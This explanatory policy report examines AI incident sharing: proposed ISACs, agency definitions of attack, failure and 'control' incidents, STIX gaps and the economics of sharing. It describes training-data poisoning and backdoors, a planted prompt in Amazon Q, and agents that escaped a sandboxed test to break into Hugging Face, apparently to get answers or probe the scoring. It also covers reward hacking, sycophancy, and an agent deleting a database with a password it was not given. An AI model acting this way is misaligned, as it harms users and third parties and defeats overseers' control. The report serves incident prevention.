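The argument is less persuasive for attacks on AI, which were the examples in the plan. Suppose someone poisons the training data of a model that banks, hospitals and power companies all use. A firewall won't help any of them, and each industry's center may see only a few odd results. The developer is the one who can inspect the training data and replace the model. A center that brought the developer together with users from all three industries could connect the cases sooner.

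Developers can also see attacks that their customers can't. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points to an attack that Anthropic detected through its internal monitoring, and concludes that AI companies and the government need to share information. That is a good reason to include developers, but not by itself a reason to found a new organisation, because the IT-ISAC could create a group for developers and exchange warnings with the other centers. If it did, and developers took part, most of the case for a separate center to handle attacks would disappear.

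The IT-ISAC's post presents sharing as a way to understand adversaries and their methods. It doesn't address failures without an attacker, such as the one involving the freight company's agent. Existing centers might be able to handle such a case, but their experience with criminals doesn't show that they can.

### A center for the developers

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, support an AI-ISAC led by DHS, but theirs would let frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, exchange threat intelligence with national security agencies. The Action Plan's sentence calls for sharing information across infrastructure sectors and doesn't mention developers.

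Their proposal stems from concern about attacks on AI integrity, which they define as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise a system's behaviour. An attacker might make a model less capable or train it to serve the attacker. A simple version of the second attack is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase. In a more advanced version, which they think is beyond current models, the model would serve the attacker in many situations without a trigger.

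They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models needed roughly the same number of documents as smaller ones. An attacker may therefore need to corrupt only a tiny part of a huge training set, which a developer checking samples of the data could easily miss.

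Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the danger with an imagined attack in 2028. Chinese intelligence operatives break into an AI company and learn how it filters training data. They then fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filter. The company trains its next coding agent on this material, and the agent adds subtle security flaws to American software. Banks and government agencies use the software for nine months before the company's researchers discover what happened.

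An intelligence agency might know that the operatives were interested in training data, and the developer would know what its filters had let through. Either might find the attack sooner with the other's information. Infrastructure companies would mostly see bugs that look like ordinary mistakes. A center without developers would lack the members best placed to act against this kind of attack.

The plan doesn't exclude developers, and DHS could admit them under the existing wording. Cybersecurity Dive assumed in its February report that the center would help AI companies exchange information. A channel restricted to a few developers and security agencies might protect secrets well, but the bank that needs to replace the compromised agent would hear about the problem only if someone decided to tell it. Developers may need a smaller group for sensitive material inside a larger center that can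 warn everyone else.

Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorists. Their center could therefore cover an agent that tampered with another model's training without a person telling it to, but it would not cover one that misunderstood its instructions and deleted a database, because nobody had secretly altered the model.

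### How experts ranked incident sharing

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks information and incident sharing second among the most important areas for AI security, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. It ranks sharing sixth on a separate list of the most cost-effective areas.

The rankings are based on the judgement of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Structured interviews produced the initial results, which a workshop with people from several sectors then refined. Participants identified areas where progress would help and ranked them by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Specialists then wrote a section on each area, drawing on their own knowledge and research.

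The result is an organised summary of expert opinion and doesn't measure how many incidents a sharing system would prevent. The group was so small that inviting a few different experts might have changed the order. The difference between second place and sixth also matters little, because the two lists answer different questions. Still, sharing made both lists, while many of the other areas appear on only one.

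Some of the researchers could also profit from the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop. Another researcher co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents. They disclose this, and RAND, the research institute where several of the others work, had independent reviewers check for bias. The conflict seems less serious for incident sharing than for testing and audits, which Irregular sells directly.

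Gekker and colleagues want dedicated systems to carry threat intelligence, incident reports and "security lessons" among AI labs, industry and government. That is broader than the plan's "threat information", since a lesson doesn't have to involve an intruder. They also treat AI agents as a possible source of danger, and the fifth item on their list of cost-effective areas is research on how an advanced AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on. The systems they describe would plainly cover a report of an agent that escaped its test environment, but probably not a report of one that gave customers wrong prices, unless someone considered that a security problem.

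A sceptic could accept the ranking and still oppose a new center. Experts may agree that sharing is valuable while companies hesitate to hand over sensitive information, as some did when the National Cyber Director's office sent its questions. The list of cost-effective areas also ranks response playbooks third, above sharing. The administration had already recommended work on playbooks, and a short-staffed agency might reasonably finish them first. But a playbook written without other companies' incident reports will tend to prepare its readers only for the incidents its writers knew about.

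### A threat fusion center

Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. In American security policy, a fusion center is a place where several organisations combine information they would otherwise hold separately. Her argument starts from a dispute between the government and Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the government forced the company to withdraw Mythos 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the government had acted because of a narrow way around the safeguards. It restored access on June 30, after the two sides reached an agreement.

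Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game". The government and the company had no shared set of facts and no routine for establishing one, so they made up the rules as they went. She wants them to build relationships and procedures before another model causes a similar crisis.

She expects that crisis to involve something other than hacking, perhaps biology, and thinks channels designed for cyber threats won't be enough. Cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and organisations already share unclassified information about them. Cases of people using AI to make biological weapons are rare, and most of what the government knows about such plans is highly classified. An ISAC would have almost no member reports to analyse, while intelligence agencies keep the information that would help developers.

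Hersman cites two related proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the government to designate one "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for sharing national security intelligence with frontier developers. Together, these proposals would give developers more information as well as collect it from them.

A fusion center would have trouble reaching anyone else. Classified intelligence may help a developer decide what its model should refuse to explain, but a hospital that uses the model is unlikely to have staff with the security clearances to read it. Trust is another problem, as Hersman acknowledges. A developer that has just seen the government withdraw its product may suspect that the government will use anything it reports as grounds to do so again. Hersman argues that the two sides need more contact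 because trust is low. That may be right for intelligence that only the government has, but a center outside the government might get a franker report from a developer whose own agent has failed.

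## How does a failure without an attacker differ from an attack?

US agencies have defined AI incidents three times since January 2025. CISA started with attacks on AI systems. NIST then proposed a category for harm that AI systems cause, and in October 2026 three agencies defined incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits without anyone telling it to.

### The official definitions

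*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, quotes CISA's definition from its playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The definition covers anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or the information stored on any of them. Stealing a model breaches its confidentiality, poisoning its training data damages its integrity, and flooding it with requests until it stops responding takes away its availability.

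CISA didn't mention an adversary here, but "without lawful authority" has nearly the same effect. A developer has the right to change its own model, so making the model worse by mistake isn't an AI cybersecurity incident. The freight company's agent is a harder case. The company had authorised it to delete old files, but it deleted the customer database, so one could argue that it acted without authority. However, the phrase more naturally describes a person who breaks the law, and the database was on an ordinary server that the AI had neither created nor enabled.

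Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories at NIST's May 14, 2026 workshop. In an AI cybersecurity incident, the AI is the "object", because an adversary compromises its security. They kept the playbook's definition for this category. Their examples include model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model malicious instructions, often hidden in a web page or email that it reads.

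In an AI-induced incident, the AI is the "subject", meaning its development, use or malfunction caused harm. Malfunctions include hallucinations, reward hacking (a model scores well on a task in a way its designers didn't intend) and sycophancy (a model tells users what they want to hear) that encourages delusions or self-harm.

Some AI-induced incidents do involve an attacker. Raunak and Cihon include people who misuse a working model, such as a government that runs hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider. Unlike a hallucination, such an operation leaves names and addresses that other providers could search for, so an ISAC could handle it much as it handles malware.

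The AI-induced category also excludes near misses, because it requires harm. Raunak and Cihon suggested that NIST might count only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. In that case, a freight company's lost customer records probably wouldn't qualify.

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), from the same workshop, sorts incidents by the role AI played. AI can be the victim of an attack, a deceiver that writes a more convincing phishing email, or a "force multiplier" that runs a whole hacking campaign. According to Nelson, the playbook's definition covers the victim role but not the deceiver role. This fits the IT-ISAC's view that existing centers can deal with AI-written phishing.

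According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering separate guidance for each category. Part A of its incident-response guide would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The third definition comes from voluntary guidance on "SI control incidents" that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published on October 16, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order tells agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. In a control incident, according to National Law Review, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for defining the task or keeping humans in charge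 of it. A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one.

The agencies contrast a control incident, where the AI system is the source, with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. A control incident can also cause harm outside cybersecurity. The agencies' examples include agents that operate physical equipment in unauthorised ways, contact outsiders without permission or make unauthorised payments.

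The freight company's agent fits this definition well. Nobody told it to use the administrator's password, and any employee would have known it was off limits even without a written rule. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

### What "uninstructed" excludes

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An agent that obeys a prompt injection has followed an attacker's instruction, so the agencies don't treat its action as the primary cause of a control incident. They say the same about a model that someone has deliberately backdoored.

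Suppose the freight company's agent had read a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to find the administrator's password and delete the database. The agent would have used the same password on the same server, and the company would have lost the same records. But this would be an attack on AI, whereas the original case is a control incident.

The distinction is useful because the companies would respond differently. After the injection, they would look for the web page, block it and warn others. In the original case, there is no page to find, so the developer would have to work out why its model prioritized the space target over the age limit, and the freight company would have to remove the agent's access to the password. Removing that access would also help against the injection.

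Sycophancy falls outside the October definition for another reason. A chatbot that praises a terrible business plan has done its task badly, but it hasn't gone beyond that task or escaped human oversight. Of the three definitions, only the AI-induced category clearly includes sycophancy, and only if it causes harm.

### How many incidents had no attacker?

In the one available count, 95% of 169 AI incidents had no attacker, which leaves only eight or nine that did. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites this count from a 2021 analysis by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, and its partner BNH.AI.

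The sample consists of incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021, which probably makes attacks look rarer than they were. People who lose out because of a discriminatory hiring tool may notice and complain to a journalist, but a company whose model someone has copied may never find out, and if it does, it has good reasons to keep quiet.

In-Q-Tel also defined unintentional failure broadly, to include discrimination, user error and "opaqueness". A center for AI incidents might not want all of these. The sample ends before ChatGPT and before companies gave AI agents access to their servers. The figure is decent evidence that failures without an attacker were common, but a poor guide to their share today.

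Recent disclosures don't give a better percentage, because nobody has counted attacks over the same period in the same way. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026. About half of them affected an outside party. The writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga, thinks the true number is probably over 80.

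How often such incidents appear also depends on the test. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity, but no resulting harm, in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. One AI developer disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that one organisation's agents are safer than the other's.

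### Three incidents compared

In July 2025, an update to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, contained a planted prompt with instructions for the agent to delete files, shut down servers on AWS (Amazon's cloud service) and remove data stored there. AWS issued a patch two days after the update and published a security bulletin, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026).

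A company that received a warning could remove the affected version and search its computers for the planted text. It could also test whether its own coding agents would obey a similar instruction. It would need to know the version, the dates and the agent's permissions, but not how Amazon had trained the model.

The second incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

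Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Lebanon24, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the agents were looking for solutions to problems they had failed to solve, and that OpenAI's researchers blamed training that had rewarded such behaviour. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. The motive would affect what another developer tests for. If the agents wanted the answers, the developer would test whether its own agents steal answer keys. If they wanted to understand the scoring, it would also have to check whether its agents probe the scoring software, which they could do without accessing an answer.

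Hugging Face and other possible victims needed to know which addresses, accounts and stolen credentials were involved, just as they would after a break-in by a person. The training explanation would have been of little use to them during the intrusion.

The third incident involved no break-in. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

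OpenAI published its own explanation on May 2. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users, but the checks before launch did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

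Another developer could learn a great deal from that account, but it would have nothing to block. Here are the three incidents field by field, with the October 2026 definition applied to them in hindsight:

| Field | Amazon Q, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 | GPT-4o, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official category | AI cybersecurity incident | Control incident, and an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face | AI-induced incident, if it caused harm |
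| Who directed the harmful action | Whoever planted the prompt | Nobody | Nobody |
| What a recipient could block | The affected version and the planted text | The addresses, accounts and credentials the agents used | Nothing |
| What it could test in its own models | Whether its agents obey planted instructions | Whether its agents break rules to get a better score | Whether a new version flatters users more than the old one |
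| Context it would need | Version, dates and the agent's permissions | The task, the limits on the agents and how training rewarded them | The mix of rewards, the evaluations and the reasons for launching |
| Who could remove the cause | AWS | OpenAI | OpenAI |

From left to right, a recipient needs more and more information about the reporting company's own choices. The Amazon Q warning would be useful even if it left out how the prompt got into the update. A report on GPT-4o that left out OpenAI's choices would contain only the fact that the chatbot had been too agreeable, which its users already knew.

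### What a standard threat record can hold

Companies and centers often exchange machine-readable warnings in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which the standards body OASIS maintains. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) describes the purpose of STIX as helping security communities understand which "computer-based attacks" they are most likely to see and helping them respond to those attacks faster.

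A STIX record is a set of linked objects. Nineteen object types represent things analysts work with, such as indicators, vulnerabilities, malware and threat actors. Another 18 represent technical facts, including internet addresses, files and email messages. An analyst can link a file to the malware it contains and the malware to the group that uses it, then attach a TLP label. STIX has standard lists of attackers' motives and levels of sophistication, but no list of the ways a company can cause an accident.

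OASIS left the incident object as a stub for others to fill out with extensions. OASIS's draft *Incident Extension Suite* (2024) adds separate objects for events, their impacts and the tasks that responders carry out. An event doesn't have to be the work of an attacker. OASIS gives the example of an event caused by a user's or administrator's mistake. Analysts can also record that a responder accidentally caused a new event while dealing with an earlier one.

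The freight company could therefore use this extension to record details of its deleted database, including when the deletion happened, how many customers it affected and how easily the company could recover. The impact categories include financial loss, physical damage and damage to others, as well as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

The agent itself is harder to record. The extension lets an analyst record that a "tool" performed an event, but in STIX a tool means legitimate software that attackers can use. If the analyst entered the agent as a tool, the recipients' software might treat the incident as an attack.

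The larger gaps concern causes:

| Information | Where it goes in STIX |
|---|---|
| Address, file or account that an intruder used | Objects for technical facts |
| Warning to look for that address or file | Indicator |
| Person or group responsible | Threat actor or intrusion set |
| Fix | Course of action |
| Harm, and how far the victim can recover | Impact, in the draft extension |
| The agent's assignment and the limit it broke | No field |
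| Reward that encouraged the behaviour in training | No field |
| Evaluation that the developer didn't run | No field |
| Decision to launch despite testers' doubts | No field |

An analyst can still describe all of this in the report's text or in an attached note, but software can't reliably compare such text across reports. If ten developers had trouble with rewards based on user ratings, they might describe the problem in ten different ways, and a center's staff would have to read every report to notice the pattern.

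STIX allows new fields, so the gaps aren't technical limits. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) recommends extending the format so that existing sharing systems can carry information about AI threats. Its examples, model poisoning attempts and prompt injection patterns, both involve an attacker.

*CTI4AI* (2022), an older proposal, is closer to what a failure report would need. It adapts STIX by adding objects for the kinds of users a threat could affect, the uses of the AI system, and how its developers built and operate it. The last object would suit a description of a training reward. But the format was meant for vulnerabilities that testers find by attacking a model, and its example was an image classifier, so it would need further changes to record a missed evaluation or a bad launch decision.

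Eurasia Review argues that near-miss reports should cover an agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and what effects it had. These items would suit the freight company's case well but GPT-4o's less well, because GPT-4o crossed no obvious boundary and the important facts came before its launch.

No common format has emerged yet. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues listed a taxonomy of AI security incidents and a standard way to describe near misses among projects that someone should take on. People at NIST's May workshop also wanted common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

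### Why indicators expire and causes last

STIX allows for indicators that are useful only for a short time. Anomali's *Supported Attributes for STIX Entities* shows that every indicator must have a date from which it is valid and can also have an expiry date. An attacker can change the wording of a prompt injection as easily as an address or a file. Once users of Amazon Q had installed the patch, a warning about the old version was of little further use.

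Delay therefore makes an indicator much less useful. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system. By then, an address might still help someone search old logs, but blocking it probably wouldn't stop anything.

A finding about causes can remain useful after that kind of delay because training rewards, unlike a criminal's methods, don't change in response to a warning. If rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings encouraged flattery in April 2025, a developer planning the same reward a year later would still want to know.

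It is hard for a developer to tell whether the finding applies to its own model. Any company can block an attacker's address, but another developer may give user ratings less weight than OpenAI did, combine them with other rewards or start from a model that behaves differently. The same reward could then do no harm, or more harm than it did at OpenAI. Even the company that had the incident may struggle to confirm the cause because, as ExecutiveGov notes, an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

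It therefore makes sense to treat a causal finding as a hypothesis and to share a test for it. To test for sycophancy, a developer could ask its model to assess the same weak business plan twice, saying first that the user wrote it and then that a rival did. If the model rates the plan much higher when it is attributed to the user, the developer has a problem whether or not its rewards resemble OpenAI's. Sharing the test also reveals less about the sender's training than a full explanation would.

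Attacks have lasting causes too. Help Net Security, summarising a CIS report, says prompt injection works because language models don't separate instructions from other data. Targeted training helps, but not enough. This explanation still holds after the Amazon Q patch. It is also more certain to apply to other companies' models than OpenAI's finding about user ratings, because it concerns how language models work in general. Model changes can also make a causal finding obsolete, though usually not within days.

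### Could one record serve for both?

Some security specialists doubt that the distinction works during an actual incident. A writer from BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, argues that when investigators discover the damage, they usually don't know what the agent was trying to do. They have an account, its permissions and a log of what it did. In that log, an agent that an attacker has misled or taken over looks like any other hijacked software account, except that it acts faster. The argument appeared in an article that BeyondTrust sponsored, and Lebanon24 summarises it.

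Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, 2026, but OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Until then, a form that began by asking whether an attacker was involved would have been hard to fill in correctly. An ordinary attack record would have let Hugging Face warn others about the addresses and credentials immediately.

TechRadar's writer also criticises the agencies for leaving prompt injection out of control incidents, calling it a blind spot for the companies that agents might harm. Like BeyondTrust, his company sells security products, and both companies would benefit if customers treated agents mainly as a security problem. But a victim has the same urgent work to do whether an agent followed a hidden instruction or acted without one.

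One record is enough for a breakout if people can add to it later. OASIS's draft extension already works roughly this way, since responders should mark an incident as "suspected" until they know enough to say more. Hugging Face could send the technical traces on the day it finds the intrusion, and OpenAI could add the task, the limits and the training reward after its investigation. Without OpenAI's part, other developers could block the intruders' addresses but wouldn't know what to test in their own agents. Under the October guidance, a report should likewise include an explanation of the agents' unsanctioned actions, not only the fact that they compromised a system.

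The argument doesn't extend to the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's own staff released it through the normal process, so no investigator would have found a stolen password or an unfamiliar address. If the incident were recorded as an attack, the record would contain the product name, the dates and a paragraph of free text, which would hold everything another developer could learn from.

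## Why do rivals share threat data, and would they share their own failures?

Competing companies share threat data because a warning takes little effort to send and they hope to receive warnings in return. Economists began modelling this exchange when ISACs were new, and some of their models predict that members will try to receive more than they send. The exchange is harder to sustain when developers report their own failures, because reporting is riskier for them and other members are less likely to notice if they keep quiet.

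### Why a company might hold back

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that each spend money on security. The more a company spends, the lower its chance of a breach, though each extra dollar helps less than the last. Its chance of a breach also falls when the other company shares what it has learned from its own spending. Each company chooses the budget that minimises its expected cost:

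(chance of a breach × loss from a breach) + spending on security

In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects the recipient as well as a dollar it spends itself. Suppose two companies would each spend $120,000 a year on their own, and each shares half of what it learns. Each can now spend $80,000 and be as safe as before, because the other's $80,000 provides another $40,000 of protection.

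If one company stops sharing but still receives reports, the other gets no help and goes back to spending $120,000. Half of that protects the first company, which can cut its own budget to $60,000, saving a further $20,000 at the other's expense. If the other company responds by no longer sharing either, both end up spending $120,000 again.

Gordon and colleagues model two companies and conclude that, without some added incentive, neither will share anything, because each will free ride, or take the benefits of sharing without contributing. They reach this result even though their model leaves out the reasons companies usually give for staying silent. In the model, a report doesn't hurt the sender's reputation, and a company gains no customers when its rival suffers a breach. They point out that gaining customers this way would give a company another reason to withhold a warning.

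Sharing doesn't always make companies safer. In one numerical example from a model of two companies, a company that receives shared information cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The company still comes out ahead because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. Its customers might not, but the model leaves out harm to anyone except the two companies.

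As a remedy, the center could charge each member for the other members' actual losses and pay that member a fixed sum. The sum would equal the losses the others would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. A member that withheld a useful warning would therefore pay for the break-in that followed. But the center would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk, which seems unrealistic. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches. Paying AI developers for each failure they report would have the same problem, since the least careful developer could earn the most.

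In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. That is consistent with free riding, but many ISACs were only a few years old then, and some companies may not have joined one.

### When competition encourages sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose are more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005) because their model includes customers. In it, two rivals choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices.

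Sharing is risky for the sender because the information may leak and drive customers away. Two examples involve CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting security problems. In January 2003, a software company called NGSS cut ties with CERT, claiming that CERT had passed its findings about software flaws to outsiders. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

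But sharing can also help both companies sell more. Customers who know the companies cooperate on security have more confidence in their products. When one company shares, demand for its rival's product rises, so the rival has less reason to cut prices. The company that shared can then charge more too. This matters most when the two products are close substitutes, because a price war would then do the most damage. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore predict more sharing in more competitive industries. They also predict more sharing by larger companies, because the benefits apply to more sales.

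The prediction depends on how sharing affects the rival. If a company's security costs grow with its sales, shared information lowers the rival's cost per sale and lets it undercut the sender, which weakens the incentive to share. If one company's sharing reduces demand for the other's product, neither company shares at all.

Customers may find it reassuring that AI developers cooperate against criminals. But if they learn that several developers have been exchanging accounts of agents that delete customers' records, they may trust all of those developers' agents less.

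Neither Gordon and colleagues nor Gal-Or and Ghose tested their results on real companies; both groups derived them from assumptions. They disagree about whether sharing leads companies to spend more or less on security. Their models are most useful for showing which assumptions matter, and the assumed effect on customers is clearly one of them.

### Two developers and a common attacker

In a simpler example with invented numbers, two AI developers, Alder and Birch, sell competing coding agents, and the same criminals attack both. Every month, each developer discovers one server that the criminals are using. A warning about that server saves the other developer $100,000 and costs the sender $20,000 in staff time.

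If both send warnings, each gains $80,000 that month. But whatever Birch does, Alder is $20,000 better off if it withholds its own warning. The same is true of Birch, so in a single month both would keep quiet and gain nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models sharing agreements as a prisoner's dilemma with many companies.

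The result can change if the developers expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose the arrangement always has a 90% chance of surviving into the next month. If it does, it will last another ten months on average. Each developer shares until it notices the other withholding something, then stops for good. Birch notices half of the warnings that Alder withholds, perhaps because investigators later find that the criminals had attacked Alder first.

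Withholding one warning saves Alder $20,000 but carries a 45% chance (half of 90%) of ending an exchange worth $800,000, or $80,000 a month for ten months. The expected loss of $360,000 exceeds the saving, so Alder sends the warning.

### When the failure is the sender's own fault

Suppose each month, each developer instead finds a fault in its own agent. Alder's agent deletes files a customer wanted to keep, even though nobody attacked the agent. A report would still save Birch $100,000, because Birch's agent could make the same mistake.

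Alder still spends $20,000 on staff time, but the report now has a 5% chance of leaking and costing Alder $1 million in lost business. That adds an expected $50,000, bringing the expected cost of reporting to $70,000. If Birch's reports cost the same to send, each developer gains only $30,000 a month from the exchange, or $300,000 over ten months.

If Birch still notices half of the reports Alder withholds, silence costs Alder an expected $135,000, so Alder would rather pay the $70,000 and report. But Birch is much less likely to notice this time, because there is no criminal who might attack Birch next, and perhaps only Alder and one customer know what happened. If Birch notices one withheld report in ten, silence costs Alder an expected $27,000, so Alder keeps quiet.

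A more embarrassing failure might have a 10% chance of leaking, which raises the cost of a report to $120,000, more than the report is worth to Birch. If every report were like this, both developers would lose money by exchanging them, no matter how long they expected to work together.

| What Alder could report | Cost of sending | If Birch notices half of withheld reports | If Birch notices one in ten |
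|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' server | $20,000 | Alder shares | Alder shares |
| Its own agent's mistake | $70,000 | Alder shares | Alder keeps quiet |
| A more embarrassing mistake | $120,000 | Alder keeps quiet | Alder keeps quiet |

In general, Alder shares if its loss from sending data is less than the product of three things: the chance that Birch would notice its silence, the chance that the arrangement continues, and the value of the future exchange. A larger loss weakens the case for sharing in two ways, because it also makes the future exchange less valuable.

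The example assumes that the developers are the same size and have equally useful information to report every month. It also assumes that Birch never mistakes a quiet month for a withheld report. In reality, a developer that reports no failures may be careful or secretive, and its rivals may not know which. Naghizadeh and Liu show that imperfect monitoring, through a shared rating system or each company's own observations, can still support sharing if companies care enough about the future. But a rating system can do little to reveal a failure that nobody outside the developer has heard of.

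A failure report may also be worth less than the example assumes, because Birch's agent may not have the same fault as Alder's. If the fault is often missing from the other company's agent, the average report is worth less than $100,000, and a smaller cost is enough to stop companies from sharing.

### Free riding with plenty of data

A member can also free ride while appearing to contribute. *Beyond Free Riding* (Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) points out that a company can avoid the work of checking and filtering its data by submitting raw records of suspicious events. Judged by volume, that company would look generous. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a member that sends indicators too old for anyone to use.

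Al-Ibrahim and colleagues propose scoring contributions on whether they are correct, relevant to other members, useful for detecting attacks and different from what members already have. They tried the method on labels that antivirus companies had given malware samples on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service. They report that it could identify low-quality contributions, which a simple count could not.

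The method needs a set of reliable answers to compare contributions with. For malware, these can be samples that experts have already identified. A center for AI failures would first have to build a similar set from cases whose causes investigators had established, and such cases are scarcer and harder to check.

Free riding can also spread. Dunnett, Pal and Jadidi observe in *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) that senders bear nearly all the risk. A company that admits to a ransomware attack may lose customers or see its share price fall, while a company that reads the report risks almost nothing. Contributors accept this risk as long as they receive useful information in return. If too many members only read, contributors get less for the same risk and may cut back too.

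### The government's automated feed

Since 2016 CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free, voluntary service that passes machine-readable threat data between government agencies, companies and others. It also carries defensive measures, which are ways to detect or stop a threat. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the department's inspector general, gives these figures:

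| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general had already criticised the decline in a September 2024 report. That report also found that information about the program's funding was missing, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that shared indicators fell 93% between 2020 and 2022 and notes a lack of outreach by CISA.

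Much of the fall in volume occurred because a single federal partner, which had shared about 9 million indicators and defensive measures, stopped taking part in 2022. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year. It supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal one. Without its contributions, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million. The yearly totals are therefore poor evidence of whether the typical participant was sharing more or less.

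They are also a poor measure of quality. AIS was growing quickly in 2019 and 2020, but the inspector general found that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024).

For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 participants what they thought of AIS. Only ten replied, all private organisations, and they described it as useful and effective. This is weak evidence, because participants who like a service are probably more likely to answer questions about it. The inspector general counted participants and indicators but did not estimate how many attacks AIS had prevented. CISA spends about $1 million a month on the service, and these figures don't show whether it is worth the cost.

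Free riding doesn't fully explain the decline. AIS costs nothing to join, so a free rider would stay and keep receiving data, but about two-thirds of participants had left by 2024. Some may have decided that the data wasn't worth the work of processing. An AI incident center could have the same problem even if its members were willing to report, because failure reports take more work to use than indicators do.

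### Why a developer might report anyway

Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, write that AI developers have reason to hide their own incidents. A developer that reports its incidents risks its reputation and can't be sure that its competitors will report theirs. But they also warn that if people can't tell which developers deserve trust, they may lose trust in AI systems generally. In that case, a developer loses trust because of its rivals' failures as well as its own.

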